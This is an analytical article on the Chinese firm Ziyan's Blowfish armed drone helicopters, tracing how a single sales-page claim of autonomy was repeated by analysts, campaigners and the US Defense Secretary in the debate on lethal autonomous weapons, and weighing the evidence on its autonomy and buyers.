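# Ziyan's Blowfish drones in the debate on lethal autonomous weapons

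## Ziyan, the Blowfish and the dispute over autonomous weapons

The Blowfish A2 and Blowfish A3 are small, uncrewed electric helicopters that can carry weapons. Ziyan, a drone company in Zhuhai, southern China, builds them and offers them for export. Since 2019, US officials, policy analysts and campaigners for a new treaty have cited the two models as a sign that autonomous weapons are already on the market. An autonomous weapon, once activated, uses sensor data to select and attack targets without a person choosing each one. The UN calls such weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, and campaigners call them "killer robots".

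The Blowfish is a minor product by the standards of military aviation. At the 2018 air show where Ziyan was handing out brochures for the A2, a Chinese state company unveiled a stealth drone with a 22-metre wingspan. But the Blowfish gave people arguing about autonomous weapons a concrete case. Much of that argument in 2019 concerned machines that did not yet exist, or whose workings armies kept secret. The Blowfish had a name, a manufacturer, published dimensions and a stand at arms fairs, and its maker advertised it in the language of artificial intelligence. It also came from China, which in 2018 had backed a ban at the UN on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing or producing them. An export that looked autonomous seemed to show what that position allowed.

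### The company

Ziyan was founded in 2015 in Zhuhai's national hi-tech zone, according to China Daily's *Weaponized chopper drone debuts at Russian air show* (2019). It showed its first drone at the Zhuhai air show a year later. By August 2019 it held four invention patents and 28 lesser "utility model" patents, which suggests a small engineering firm more than a large arms manufacturer. The company now trades as Ziyan Technology, but older sources call it Zhuhai Ziyan Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Company.

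The best available account of Ziyan's ownership is *“Private” Chinese Aerospace Defense Companies* (Hull, Markov and Griffin, 2020), a survey for the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, which lists Ziyan as a private firm. The title puts "private" in quotation marks because the word means only that the Chinese state, the Communist Party and the army do not own the whole of a company. A private firm must still have a Party committee, and under "military-civil fusion", China's policy of pooling civilian and military technology, it must hand over whatever technology the state requests. The only official tie the survey records for Ziyan is to the police. In June 2018, Ziyan signed a cooperation agreement with a company of the Ministry of Public Security, which gave it a way into the police-equipment business. Nothing in the survey's entry makes Ziyan an arm of the Chinese military,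 but under the system the survey describes, the company could refuse the military little.

Most of Ziyan's current range is civilian. *ZIYAN Tech*, the company's entry in the Unmanned Systems Technology trade directory, lists helicopters for inspecting power lines, spotting forest fires, mapping terrain and carrying cargo to ships. *Heavy Lift Unmanned Helicopter Tested in High Altitude Mountains* (Simpson, 2021) describes a civilian trial in which a Blowfish A2 carried goods in the mountains of south-western China, where rural communities are hard to supply by road.

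The military business also continues. The same directory entry advertises a kit that links up to 30 multirotor drones in a swarm under one controller, with "visual guidance" for attacking moving targets, and another kit that gives small piloted drones AI target recognition and tracking. Neither is a Blowfish. The newest Blowfish is the A4, which can lift 15 kg. *Ziyan Unveils Next-Gen Multi-Purpose Unmanned Helicopter* (Macey, 2024) presented it as a machine for long-range mapping and cargo. The directory lists cameras, laser scanners, searchlights and firefighting gear as its payloads, but no weapons. An armed A4 would be mechanically easy to build, but there is no good evidence that Ziyan sells one.

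The Middle East remains central to Ziyan's plans. In February 2026, at an unmanned-systems exhibition in Abu Dhabi, the company announced a ten-year agreement with AxisNova Technology, a firm in the United Arab Emirates. Hannam (2026) reported in *ZIYAN Secures 10-Year Strategic Partnership for Middle East Operations* that AxisNova is to take over technical support, after-sales service and regional operations for the whole Blowfish series. The announcement does not distinguish between armed and unarmed helicopters. Whether any government has sanctioned Ziyan is unconfirmed.

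### The aircraft and its weapons

The Blowfish has an ordinary helicopter layout, except that its fuselage has no belly. A thin spine runs from nose to tail, and the load hangs underneath it. This leaves room to swap a camera for a radar, a jammer, a gun or a rack of bombs. It is slower and has less range than a small fixed-wing drone, but it can hover and operate from a ship.

Ziyan told the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that the A2 is 1.87 metres long and 62 centimetres tall, with a maximum take-off weight of 38 kg (*Oddly shaped Chinese combat-ready helicopter drone popular in international market*, 2019). The A3 is slightly longer, at about 2 metres, and half a metre wide. Beyond the dimensions, the published figures differ. Other figures come from StrategyPage (2018), Air Recognition's report on the Russian air show where the A3 appeared (*MAKS 2019*), an undated description by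 Army Recognition, and an Unmanned Systems Technology listing for a heavier variant, the A3 Max.

| Source | Model | Weight | Payload | Endurance or distance | Top speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global Times | A2 | 38 kg at take-off | 12 kg | not given | 130 km/h |
| StrategyPage | A2 | not given | 7 kg over 20 km | 60 minutes with only a camera | 145 km/h |
| Simpson | A2 | not given | 12 kg | more than 50 km | not given |
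| Air Recognition | A3 | 38 kg | 15 kg | 90 minutes | not given |
| Army Recognition | A3 | 12 kg | not given | 60 minutes | 100 km/h |
| Unmanned Systems Technology | A3 Max | 45 kg at take-off | 15 kg | 65 minutes | 90 km/h |

Some of these differing figures are probably compatible. A battery-powered helicopter flies for less time with a heavier load, so an A2 may well carry 12 kg at most and 7 kg over a useful distance. The A3's weight of 12 kg can hardly include a load and is perhaps that of the bare airframe, since the A3 Max weighs 16.8 kg on its own and 45 kg at take-off. The difference between 60 and 90 minutes for the A3 is harder to explain. Most of the numbers seem to come from Ziyan, and none of these outlets reports an independent test.

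Even so, they are good enough to show what sort of weapon the Blowfish is. At its cruising speed of 50 to 75 km/h, the A3 can fly to a point some 25 to 37 km away and back in an hour, if it spends no time hovering over a target. That fits the 30 km reach of its control link. The Blowfish suits a border post, a patrol ship or a small infantry unit, and Ziyan suggested to Global Times that the Chinese army could issue it to basic combat units for reconnaissance and attack.

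The simplest armament is the mortar shell, which the helicopter drops from a hover, without a launcher or recoil. A company video showed an A2 releasing four bombs that burst a few metres above the target. Dominguez's *PLAGF's Tibet Military District orders new VTOL UAVs, says report* includes a photograph from Chinese state television of an A2 with a rack for four mortar bombs. According to a separate Global Times report, the A2 can carry several 60 mm mortar shells or a 35 to 40 mm grenade launcher. A 60 mm shell weighs under 2 kg, so four are well within the A2's 12 kg payload.

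Ziyan reshaped the A3's airframe so that a machine gun could fire at more angles in flight. Air Recognition also lists small rockets, riot-control devices and a magazine of eight vertical tubes for dropping either 60 mm shells or 81 mm grenades from at least 300 metres up. If the "grenades" are ordinary 81 mm mortar bombs, which weigh around 4 kg each, a 15 kg payload allows only three, not eight. Sales material for small armed drones often describes what fits on the aircraft without showing that it can fly fully loaded.

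Ziyan was already pitching the A2 to foreign buyers at the Zhuhai air show in November 2018. The AFP report *China steps up drone race with stealth aircraft* (Ehret, 2018) quoted Wu Xiaozhen, the company's overseas project director, as saying there was "a real need for military drones" in the Middle East. Wu's brochure showed the A2 with Kevlar armour, and an AK-47 or a machine gun was available. Wu said: "Different weapons can be installed, whatever the customer wants." Abu Dhabi was already a customer, Saudi Arabia and Pakistan were in talks, and Ziyan hoped to sell to Western countries too.

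The pitch made commercial sense because the United States had long restricted exports of armed drones. Although it relaxed some of the rules for allies in April 2018, even Jordan had been unable to buy American ones. Chinese manufacturers met the demand at competitive prices. By then, Iraq's army had carried out at least 260 strikes with the CH-4, a much larger Chinese drone.

In Ehret's account, Wu talked about guns, quality and markets, not about a helicopter that picks its own targets. Earlier that year, when Ziyan brought an early Blowfish with dummy mortar grenades to the Eurosatory arms fair in Paris, Army Recognition called it "remotely-controlled". The AI vocabulary became prominent in 2019. By the Russian air show that August, a Ziyan representative was describing AI-based positioning and aiming, automatic route planning and flight in formation, China Daily reported. Only some of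 these functions bear on whether a weapon is autonomous.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An attack by an armed drone involves flying the aircraft, finding a possible target, choosing it as the thing to attack, and attacking it. Software can do any one of these steps and leave the rest to a person. A weapon is autonomous when the machine both chooses the target and attacks it.

Suppose an operator marks a road junction on a map, and a Blowfish flies there and hovers without anyone steering it. The operator sees a lorry on the video, judges it to be a military target and releases a mortar shell. The flight was automatic, but the weapon was not autonomous, because a person chose the target. Now suppose the operator steers the helicopter to the junction by hand, then switches on software that bombs any vehicle it classifies as military in the camera feed. The Blowfish is then an autonomous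 weapon, even though a person flew it there, because the software chooses the targets.

This is why some of Ziyan's more striking claims matter less than they seem to. According to Army Recognition, a group of A3s can exchange data in flight, hold formation and avoid one another even after losing the signal from the ground. That makes the drones partly autonomous, but only in how they fly. Software that detects a moving object and keeps the camera on it is closer to an autonomous weapon because it finds potential targets, but its use does not establish whether a person or the software decides to strike.

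Many armed drones with such software need a person to authorise each attack, even if the drone found and tracked the target itself. A drone that waits for approval may have the same airframe, camera and bomb rack as one that does not, and the difference may be one software setting. So neither a photograph of a Blowfish with mortar shells nor a table of its weights and speeds can show that it is an autonomous weapon.

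Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of over 300 non-governmental organisations, seeks a treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. The Dutch peace organisation PAX is among its leading members. The coalition's standard is meaningful human control, which requires more than human approval of a strike. A person must have enough judgement over the target, time and place of an attack to be responsible for it. For example, an operator might receive a stream of alerts, each with a blurred image and a few seconds in which to press "yes". A human would have approved every strike, but it is much more doubtful that anyone would be exercising meaningful control. The coalition's description of its goals ties the phrase to responsibility and accountability but sets no threshold, such as a minimum time for the decision or a minimum of information about the target. That vagueness makes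 the principle easier for many governments to support, but it also makes it harder to say whether a particular drone meets it.

### The talks in Geneva

The main diplomatic forum for these questions has been the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that uses separate protocols to restrict particular kinds of arms, including landmines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its member states began discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva in 2014, and since 2017 they have held the formal talks in a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite its name, the group consists of state delegations acting on instructions from their governments, and campaigners attend only as observers. The CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block a rule that nearly all the others want. Consensus also gives every government influence over the definitions. Any protocol on autonomous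 weapons would need the agreement of countries that are developing them, and those countries might accept only a definition so narrow that it excludes a drone like the Blowfish.

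## What officials, analysts and campaigners use the Blowfish to show

The Blowfish entered the debate through a report from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, rather than through the talks in Geneva. In the second half of 2018 the American analyst Gregory Allen went to China four times for conferences on AI, and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives there. His findings appeared in the report, *Understanding China's AI Strategy*, in February 2019. Only three of its sentences describe the Blowfish. Over the next nine months a peace organisation, a non-profit institute and a defence news site repeated parts of that passage, and the US Defense Secretary probably drew on it in a speech.

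### The warning about exports

Allen described a mismatch between what Chinese officials said about military AI and what Chinese companies sold. The officials seemed worried, and one told Allen that AI would "lower the threshold of military action", because a state that risks machines instead of soldiers has less reason to hold back. But Zeng Yi, a senior executive at the arms manufacturer NORINCO, told a forum in Beijing in October 2018 that "in future battlegrounds, there will be no people fighting", and predicted that lethal autonomous weapons would be commonplace by 2025.

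Allen used the Blowfish as evidence that companies were already acting on such forecasts. Allen wrote that Chinese manufacturers were selling "armed drones with significant amounts of combat autonomy", and named only the A2 in that passage. The evidence for its autonomy was a line on Ziyan's website, where the company wrote that the A2 "autonomously performs more complex combat missions". The examples it gave were precision strikes and two kinds of surveillance, one "fixed-point" and the other "fixed-range".

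The passage was fairly careful. Allen wrote of "significant amounts" of autonomy, which is less than full autonomy, and noted that people still operated many current drones remotely. Allen also did not treat the exports as proof that the officials were lying about their fears, since governments have often deplored an arms race while taking part in it. The heading above the passage was blunter: "China already exports armed autonomous platforms and surveillance AI."

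Mark Esper, then US Defense Secretary, took the warning to a much larger audience on 5 November 2019, in a speech to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on the subject. The Pentagon published the speech as *Remarks by Secretary Esper at National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Esper first said that the Chinese government was already exporting some of its most advanced military drones to the Middle East and was preparing to export stealth drones. He then said, separately, that Chinese manufacturers were "selling drones advertised as capable of full autonomy", including the ability to carry out "lethal targeted strikes".

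Esper named no company, but the speech follows Allen's report so closely that whoever drafted it very probably consulted the report. Both move from exports to the Middle East to future stealth drones, and then to manufacturers selling autonomy. Both use the same quotation from Xi Jinping, in nearly the same translation, and the same description of cheap, long-range, autonomous submarines. The Pentagon also knew Allen's work, which Allen had presented in April 2019 in the speaker series of the Strategic Multilayer Assessment, a Pentagon programme. By November Allen was working at the Pentagon's AI centre.

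If the speech did come from the report, the wording changed from "significant amounts of combat autonomy" to "full autonomy". Neither the line from Ziyan's website nor Allen's description of the drone uses the word "full". Esper may have had another company's advertisement in mind, but nothing in the speech suggests this.

The Blowfish can support a warning about exports even if it is not a finished autonomous weapon. A manufacturer that advertises autonomous strikes presumably thinks its customers want them, and some of the likely customers were governments that could not get armed drones from the United States. *State of AI* (Slijper, Beck and Kayser, 2019), a survey of military AI in seven countries for the peace organisation PAX, quotes the main American rule on human control, a 2012 Pentagon directive. Under it, a semi-autonomous drone that loses contact with its operator must not attack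 targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The directive does not bind foreign armies that buy the Blowfish, which make their own rules. If a buyer can remove the need for human approval just by changing a setting, outsiders would be unlikely to notice, which is a good reason to worry when the drone is sold.

However, the contrast with the United States is smaller than Esper suggested. Slijper and colleagues pointed out that the US directive does not define "appropriate levels of human judgment", and that three senior officials can approve weapons outside its limits. Esper's example of good military AI was a tank whose software scans the horizon, distinguishes a civilian lorry from an enemy vehicle and turns the gun before "the man in the loop" decides whether to fire. A Blowfish that found a target, tracked it and waited for a person's approval to fire would be the same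 sort of weapon, and Ziyan's description does not rule this out.

Esper also used the speech to ask Congress for steady funding and technology companies for their help, and his main message about AI was "We have to get there first." A rival already selling autonomous weapons strengthened his case. His warning could still be true, but his interest in persuading his audience is a reason to keep the words "advertised as", which journalists soon dropped.

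Two trade publications ran headlines that went beyond what Esper had said: Defense One's *SecDef: China Is Exporting Killer Robots to the Mideast* and Inside Defense's *China exporting lethal, autonomous weapons to Middle East, Esper warns* (2019). Esper had called the drones bound for the Middle East "advanced". He had also mentioned drones advertised as autonomous, but did not identify their manufacturers' customers. Defense One's reporter also wrote that Esper had acknowledged Chinese sales of drones "capable of taking life with little or no human oversight". The reporter, not Esper, gave Ziyan as the example.

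### The case for a treaty before the last step

Campaigners cited the same drone to support nearly the opposite policy. Esper wanted the United States to win the race, but Slijper and colleagues wanted governments to ask how to prevent one, because states racing each other would have little time to think about what they were building. Their survey was the first of four PAX reports meant to dissuade companies and universities from contributing to autonomous weapons.

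They argue that autonomous weapons will emerge gradually, as armies and manufacturers automate one function after another and the human role shrinks each time. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019), PAX's later report on the arms industry, described weapons at several stages of this process. The Estonian company Milrem was developing software that lets its unmanned ground vehicle drive between waypoints and avoid obstacles, but not choose targets. The US Air Force was paying for a trial of software that would let a Reaper drone search a large area, recognise certain kinds of target and transmit their locations. The British Taranis, an experimental stealth drone, was meant to identify a target itself and then wait for an operator to verify it. Britain's Brimstone missile can already be given an area instead of a target, and it searches that area for any target of a type its users have defined.

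Each of these changes has an ordinary military justification, such as fewer operators or faster reactions. This includes the last one, removing human approval, because a drone that waits for permission is useless once the enemy jams its radio link. Slijper called the move from identifying targets to destroying them "a small step" that existing technology would allow. If so, a government that waits for proof of a fully autonomous weapon before it negotiates will face countries whose armies already have one. The campaigners therefore want the rule agreed while the weapons still need human approval.

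The Blowfish appears in the China chapter of *State of AI*, one page after a box on China's support at the UN for a ban on the use, but not the development, of lethal autonomous weapons. The placement suggests that such a ban would leave companies like Ziyan free to continue development. That point holds even if the A2 needs a person to approve every attack, since the campaigners' concern is with development. Slijper and colleagues wrote that they drew no conclusions about how autonomous the weapons in their survey were because not all the technical information is public.

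One weakness of the argument is that small steps towards autonomy do not have to lead to full autonomy. Slijper conceded that some of the weapons in *Slippery Slope* had been in service for years without causing major legal or ethical problems. Some companies have also set their own limits. The British firm QinetiQ told PAX that its policy prohibits developing any system that can fire without human intervention, and Milrem said that people should keep control of all weapons. Slijper welcomed these promises but thought that competition would push less scrupulous companies to go further unless governments set legal limits. The disagreement is therefore about whether an army that has automated everything except human approval has enough reason to keep that approval. The problem of jamming suggests that some armies will not, at least in a serious war.

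*Slippery Slope* also suggests that the Blowfish mattered little to this case. Slijper asked 50 arms manufacturers whether they were developing lethal autonomous weapons and whether they had a policy against doing so. Eleven responded, and eight answered the questions. Slijper rated 30 companies "high concern", 16 "medium concern" and four "best practice". Four of the 50 are Chinese: the state aerospace groups AVIC and CASC, NORINCO, and Yunzhou, which makes unmanned boats. Ziyan is not on the list, although about a dozen small specialist firms are, and the chapter on armed drones does not discuss the Blowfish. Stop Killer Robots, the coalition that PAX helped to found, did publish a profile of the drone in December 2021.

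The ratings reflect a company's technology less than they appear to. A company was rated "high concern" if it worked on relevant weapons, had no visible policy and did not respond meaningfully to the survey. CASC received this rating even though Slijper's email to it bounced. If Ziyan had been surveyed and had not replied, it would probably have received the same rating, and readers would have learned nothing new about the Blowfish from it.

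Slijper had turned to loitering munitions, small flying bombs that circle over an area until they find something to attack. These illustrate the campaigners' point more directly. Israel's Harpy, which China bought in the 1990s, detects enemy radars and dives into them. The Orbiter 1K, also Israeli, can find, track and attack targets by itself, but it has another mode in which a person stays involved. It is therefore documented to be an autonomous weapon in one mode and not in the other, which remains conjecture for the Blowfish.

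### Small drones in many hands

Both Esper's warning and the campaigners' case rest partly on a fear that such weapons will spread to more and more owners. Nuclear weapons need scarce, closely watched materials, whereas an armed drone needs motors, batteries, cameras and software, most of which civilian industry already makes in bulk. Slijper reported that at least 24 states had armed drones by 2019, and that one Australian company was aiming for a price of about $500 for a small flying munition. A scholar at a Chinese military think tank told Allen that arms control for AI would be uniquely difficult because AI is cheap, spreads easily and "cannot be monitored easily".

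The Blowfish is a good example of new suppliers entering the market for unmanned weapons, whether or not it is autonomous. Slijper noted that a small number of states, mainly the United States and Israel, had long dominated this market, but Ziyan, a young private company, was offering a small armed helicopter to buyers in the Middle East and the West. A treaty that only the large military powers took seriously would do little about such suppliers.

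The Blowfish is much weaker evidence for a further claim about proliferation. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Slijper quoted, has called autonomous weapons "potentially scalable weapons of mass destruction". Russell argues that if no weapon needs its own supervisor, a handful of people can launch as many as they can afford. If a person must approve each attack, the number of attacks is limited by the number of people available to judge them. A hundred Blowfish that each need an operator's decision would require many operators, or a few who approve strikes too quickly to exercise meaningful human control. So the sale of a Blowfish shows that armed drones are spreading, but it shows the spread of the weapons Russell describes only if the drone can choose and attack targets by itself. Everyone relied on the line from Ziyan's website as evidence that it could.

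### One line from a sales page

According to the footnotes, Allen took the autonomy claim from Ziyan's product page for the A2, dated January 2019 in the notes, and the sales information from Ehret's AFP report on the Zhuhai air show. Allen based the preceding sentence, about "next generation stealth drones", on an Associated Press story about a stealth aircraft at the same show.

Slijper and colleagues cited Allen, the same Ziyan page and the same AFP report. They wrote that China was developing "next generation stealth drones" and gave the Blowfish A2 and the CH-7 as examples, though Allen had treated stealth drones and the Blowfish separately. Only the CH-7, a large drone unveiled at the Zhuhai air show, is a stealth aircraft. It was meant to fly at over 800 km/h and at an altitude of 13,000 metres, while the A2 is far smaller and slower, and was already on sale. The error weakened the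 campaigners' case, because a small helicopter that a private company will sell abroad is better evidence of proliferation than a secretive state project.

Gronlund (2019) copied the mistake in *State of AI*, a summary under the same title for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced technology. Gronlund stated that all the information came from PAX and kept the words "according to the company" in front of Ziyan's claim, but left out PAX's warning that it had drawn no conclusions about real levels of autonomy.

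In November Defense One's reporter quoted the line again, this time about the A3. This may not be a mistake, since manufacturers often reuse text and Ziyan may have done so for both models. The article also cited Allen in saying that Ziyan was "negotiating" with Saudi Arabia and Pakistan, but those talks were a year old. Allen's report, published in February 2019, dates them to "November 2019", evidently a misprint for November 2018, when AFP reported them. November 2019 happened to be the month of Esper's speech, so the misprint may have made old news look current.

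| Date (2019) | Who | Model | What they wrote or said | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Ziyan | A2 | "autonomously performs more complex combat missions" | its own product |
| February | Allen | A2 | "significant amounts of combat autonomy" | Ziyan's website |
| April | Slijper and colleagues | A2 | an example of "next generation stealth drones" | Allen and Ziyan's website |
| May | Gronlund | A2 | the same | PAX |
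| November | Esper | none named | "advertised as capable of full autonomy" | none given, probably Allen |
| November | Defense One | A3 | an example of the drones Esper meant | Ziyan's line and Allen |

A think tank, a peace organisation, a technology institute and a defence news site, which have different politics, all seem to agree that the Blowfish is autonomous. Their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had investigated separately, but none of the writers describes a test, a manual or a conversation with someone who had operated the drone. If Ziyan's marketing exaggerated the drone's autonomy, they are all wrong, and more reports of this kind would add little evidence.

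The line is also vague. "Autonomously" could apply to the strikes as well as the reconnaissance, which is how a worried reader would take it. The line could also describe a helicopter whose only autonomous function is flying to a target that a person has chosen.

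## Whether the Blowfish is an autonomous weapon, and who has bought it

Global Times based *Chinese helicopter drones capable of intelligent swarm attacks* (2019) on a statement in which Ziyan described a Blowfish attack from start to finish. *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021) drew on that article to profile the drone for Stop Killer Robots and PAX. It is more specific than PAX's earlier *State of AI*, which Kayser co-wrote and which quoted Ziyan's sales page. The new profile's entry on autonomy lists automatic recognition and tracking of targets, then "automatic target engagement after approval of human operator for an attack".

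If a person has to approve each target, the Blowfish is not an autonomous weapon. Some of the best evidence against calling it one comes from the campaign against killer robots. In a paper for the campaign covering ten military systems from six countries, including the Blowfish, Kayser wrote that the systems were not necessarily autonomous weapons and that most left room for a human decision at the point of attack.

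### From take-off to strike

Ziyan's claims cover every step of an attack but rarely mention a person.

| Step | Ziyan's claim | Human role |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | up to ten helicopters take off by themselves | pushes one button |
| Navigation | they avoid collisions and find their way to a "designated target" | presumably designates the target |
| Object recognition | software identifies vehicles, drones or people, using visible light and infrared | none stated |
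| Tracking | software follows the object | none stated |
| Swarm coordination | the drones organise themselves over their own network, without relying on ground control | none stated |
| Order to attack | the drones receive an order | gives it, in Kayser's reading |
| Strike | the drones attack "autonomously in a coordinated manner" | none stated |

Object recognition is the most important step before the order. Kayser took Ziyan's claim about it from a machine translation of the company's Chinese product page. The categories are coarse, so an army lorry and a baker's van both count as vehicles, and a rifleman and a farmer both count as people. If the software sorts objects only in this way, a person must still decide which are lawful targets. Neither Kayser nor Global Times gives an error rate.

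Whether the Blowfish is an autonomous weapon therefore depends largely on the order to attack. Kayser cites the Global Times article both for the drones' ability to attack autonomously and for the need for human approval, and misdates it to September 2019 instead of May. Both claims come from one sentence: "Once they receive an order to attack, they will engage the target autonomously". That sentence does not mention a human operator, but Kayser reasonably inferred one, since the article goes on to describe an operator who controls the drones from a safe distance. The article does not explain what the order covers or what the operator sees before giving it.

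Suppose an operator sees three lorries in a yard on the video, marks all three and gives one order to attack. The software then divides the lorries among the helicopters and times the attacks. Much of this is automated, but a person chose every target. Now suppose the operator marks only the yard and orders an attack on any vehicles in it. If a fourth lorry drives in after the order and the software attacks it too, the drones are autonomous weapons, because no person chose that lorry. Ziyan's sentence fits both cases. Its wording slightly favours the first, because the drones fly to a "designated target" before the order comes, which suggests that someone has already picked it. But the sentence is a newspaper's English summary of a company statement, so its exact wording is weak evidence.

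It is also unclear whether the operator can call off an attack. Kayser writes that users of the Kargu, a small Turkish attack drone, can abort a mission from its control station, and that the operator of Australia's Drone 40 can disarm it in flight. Kayser's profile of the Blowfish mentions neither ability. Being able to call off an attack may matter little when one helicopter drops a shell on a target directly below, but ten helicopters attacking several targets could take minutes, and civilians might arrive in that time.

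Air Recognition wrote that the A3 could operate in a swarm at distances of over 80 km, but its live video link to the operator reaches only 30 km. Beyond that, the operator would have no live picture on which to base an approval unless the drones relayed it to one another. The 80 km figure is also doubtful, because flying that far and back at the A3's reported top speed of 100 km/h would take 96 minutes, and Air Recognition lists its flight time as 90 minutes.

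### A selling word

Every claim in the table comes from Ziyan, through its website or Global Times, and there is no known independent test. Kayser warned that some companies use "autonomy" as a "positive marketing term", while others stress human decisions, perhaps because of the public debate about such weapons. Promotional material is therefore unreliable, because a company may exaggerate either its drone's autonomy or the operator's control.

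Ziyan may have used "autonomously" to mean only that nobody had to steer the helicopter. Army Recognition described the control station of an older model, the Blowfish I, which appeared at a South African arms fair in September 2018, as a single PC with built-in mission templates. Such a template might make a helicopter circle a point or patrol a set route. The "fixed-point" and "fixed-range" missions that Ziyan advertised for the A2 sound rather similar, so they may have been templates too.

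Independent analysts have not settled the matter either. In *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* (2020), a Brookings Institution paper, Elsa Kania called the sophistication of China's emerging systems "difficult to evaluate". She thought Esper had probably had a Ziyan product in mind, but did not assess the Blowfish itself. She was cautious about Chinese weapons generally because it is hard to tell from a drone's appearance how far it depends on remote control, and because reports in Chinese state media may be deliberate misdirection. That could include reports in Global Times, which printed much of what is publicly known about the Blowfish.

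Kania also thought the Chinese military's abilities very likely went well beyond what open sources reveal. A lack of evidence is therefore weak reassurance about the military's own weapons, but somewhat better reassurance about the Blowfish, since a company looking for foreign customers has little reason to hide what its product can do.

### Could a buyer remove the need for approval?

Even if the Blowfish normally requires a human order, that requirement may be only a software setting. Kayser wrote that many of the ten systems "could be configured" to work as autonomous weapons, and Kania wrote that certain advanced Chinese drones could be modified to operate with more autonomy instead of by remote control. But neither made the claim about the Blowfish in particular or cited a menu option, a manual or a customer who had made the change.

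The evidence of attacks without human approval is stronger for some of the other weapons in Kayser's paper. The manufacturer of the Mini Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, promises that an operator can stop an attack up to the last moment, but it also advertises a "fully autonomous" option. Kayser found this option unclear but thought it most likely meant attacking without human approval. The Kargu's manufacturer believes that a person should be involved for ethical reasons. Yet a UN report quoted by Kayser described weapons used in Libya, including the Kargu, as programmed to attack without a data link to the operator. The paper's profile of the Blowfish mentions no advertised second mode and no report of such use.

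How easily a buyer could make the change depends on details that Ziyan has not published. If a shell drops only when the operator sends a radio command, someone would have to write and test software that connects the camera to the bomb rack. If the drone's own computer already times the release, as Ziyan's description of coordinated attacks suggests, removing the need for the operator's command might take very little work. Ziyan could lock the software against changes by customers, but a customer could still ask Ziyan to make the change.

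However, a Blowfish that attacked without human approval might not be much use. If its software could recognise vehicles but not tell whose they were, it would also attack the buyer's own lorries, which would worry even an army that cared little about civilians. Removing human approval makes most sense where a commander expects to find only enemies, such as a stretch of front line or a closed area of sea. A buyer could plausibly turn the Blowfish into a crude autonomous weapon, but there is no direct evidence that anyone has.

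### The reported buyers

None of the reports of foreign sales cites a contract, a delivery record or a statement from the buyer's government. The best-supported sale is to the United Arab Emirates. In the 2018 AFP report, Ehret called Abu Dhabi "already a customer" without attributing the claim to anyone. The information probably came from Ziyan, since the words appear between two quotations from its overseas project director. Allen relied on the AFP story, so the CNAS report is not independent evidence of the sale.

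In August 2019, Air Recognition wrote that the military version of the A3 was "under deployment within Emirate forces", but gave no source. Global Times had reported in May that Ziyan was still developing the A3, so the company would have had only about three months to finish, sell and deliver it. Air Recognition may have confused the A3 with the A2, or mistaken an order for a deployment.

In April 2019 a Ziyan representative told Global Times that the company's combat-ready helicopters were operating in four countries in the Middle East, Southeast Asia and Africa, but did not name the countries. The United Arab Emirates could be one of them. Not all four necessarily had the Blowfish, since Ziyan also makes the Infiltrator, which can launch rockets and missiles, and the Parus S1, which blows itself up on its target.

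The Emirati sale is still likely. The Emirates was the largest buyer of Chinese drones between 2008 and 2018, with 22.1% of sales, according to *Drone Transfers Data*, a summary by the Washington think tank CSIS of figures from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). A few small helicopters would have been a minor purchase. SIPRI's register of arms transfers, the usual place to check a sale, covers only what SIPRI calls major weapons. Its general minimum for aircraft is a loaded weight of 500 kg, compared with 38 kg for the A2. So it remains unknown how many Blowfish the Emirates bought, which model, and whether they came with weapons.

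The evidence that Saudi Arabia and Pakistan bought the Blowfish is much weaker. AFP mentioned only talks, and there is no good evidence that either country signed a contract. Each retelling nonetheless made the talks seem more important. UAS Vision's *China Negotiates Autonomous Gunships for Pakistan and Saudi Arabia* repeated Defense One's outdated account of the talks, and its headline named China instead of Ziyan as the negotiator.

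More recent news from the Gulf mostly concerns other aircraft. Al-Monitor (2026) described a reported $5 billion agreement for a factory in Jeddah that would build about 48 Wing Loong-3 combat drones a year. Neither Beijing nor Riyadh has publicly confirmed the agreement. The Chinese drones that Al-Monitor said the Emirates had bought were also Wing Loongs, which are far larger than the Blowfish. At the 2026 exhibition where Ziyan announced its partnership with AxisNova, the Emirati arms group Edge won contracts for two types of unmanned helicopter, worth about $560 million in total, Janes reported. The smaller type, the HT-100, weighs up to 120 kg at take-off, about three times as much as the A2.

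The AxisNova agreement is indirect evidence of sales, because a company is unlikely to arrange ten years of after-sales service in a region where it neither has nor expects customers. But Hannam named no military buyer, and the customers may be civilian.

There is no known public report of a Blowfish in combat. The closest is a claim in Global Times' *Unmanned helicopters fit for high-altitude combat aid China's Tibetan military command* (2020) that the drone took part in Centre 2019, a seven-nation military exercise in Russia. The same article contains the strongest evidence that any army, in this case China's, has bought the drone.

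At the end of October 2020, during a border stand-off with India, Chinese state television reported that the army's Tibet Military Command had invited 22 private companies to present their products. Liu wrote in the South China Morning Post that they had been invited "to potentially supply" the troops. An early report in Global Times named the Blowfish A2 among the drones under review. On 19 November, Global Times reported that the command had ordered equipment from 22 manufacturers, that the purchases included the A2 and another Ziyan helicopter, the Ranger P2-X, and that troops at the border already had them.

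The order and delivery followed the invitation within about three weeks. Global Times attributed the order to state television and the description of the drones' missions to Ziyan, but gave no clear source for its statement that the A2 was among the purchases. Dominguez based his Janes report of the order on the Global Times article, and Kayser then cited Janes, so neither confirms it independently. The report is still probably true, because a Chinese state newspaper would take a risk by inventing a purchase by the Chinese army. The number of drones is undisclosed, and the army may have bought only a handful for trials. Ziyan listed transport and reconnaissance among their missions as well as "tactical strike", so the troops may not have armed them.

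Esper was worried about exports, and a purchase by the Chinese army is not evidence of those. It is more relevant to how China itself might use such weapons. Kania found no clear evidence that the Chinese military was more inclined than others to remove people from decisions, and expected it to keep them involved in the near term, partly because the technology still required human involvement. Kania was less sure that China, or any other country, would continue to keep people involved if conditions and the technology changed.

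## China's support for a ban on use but not on development

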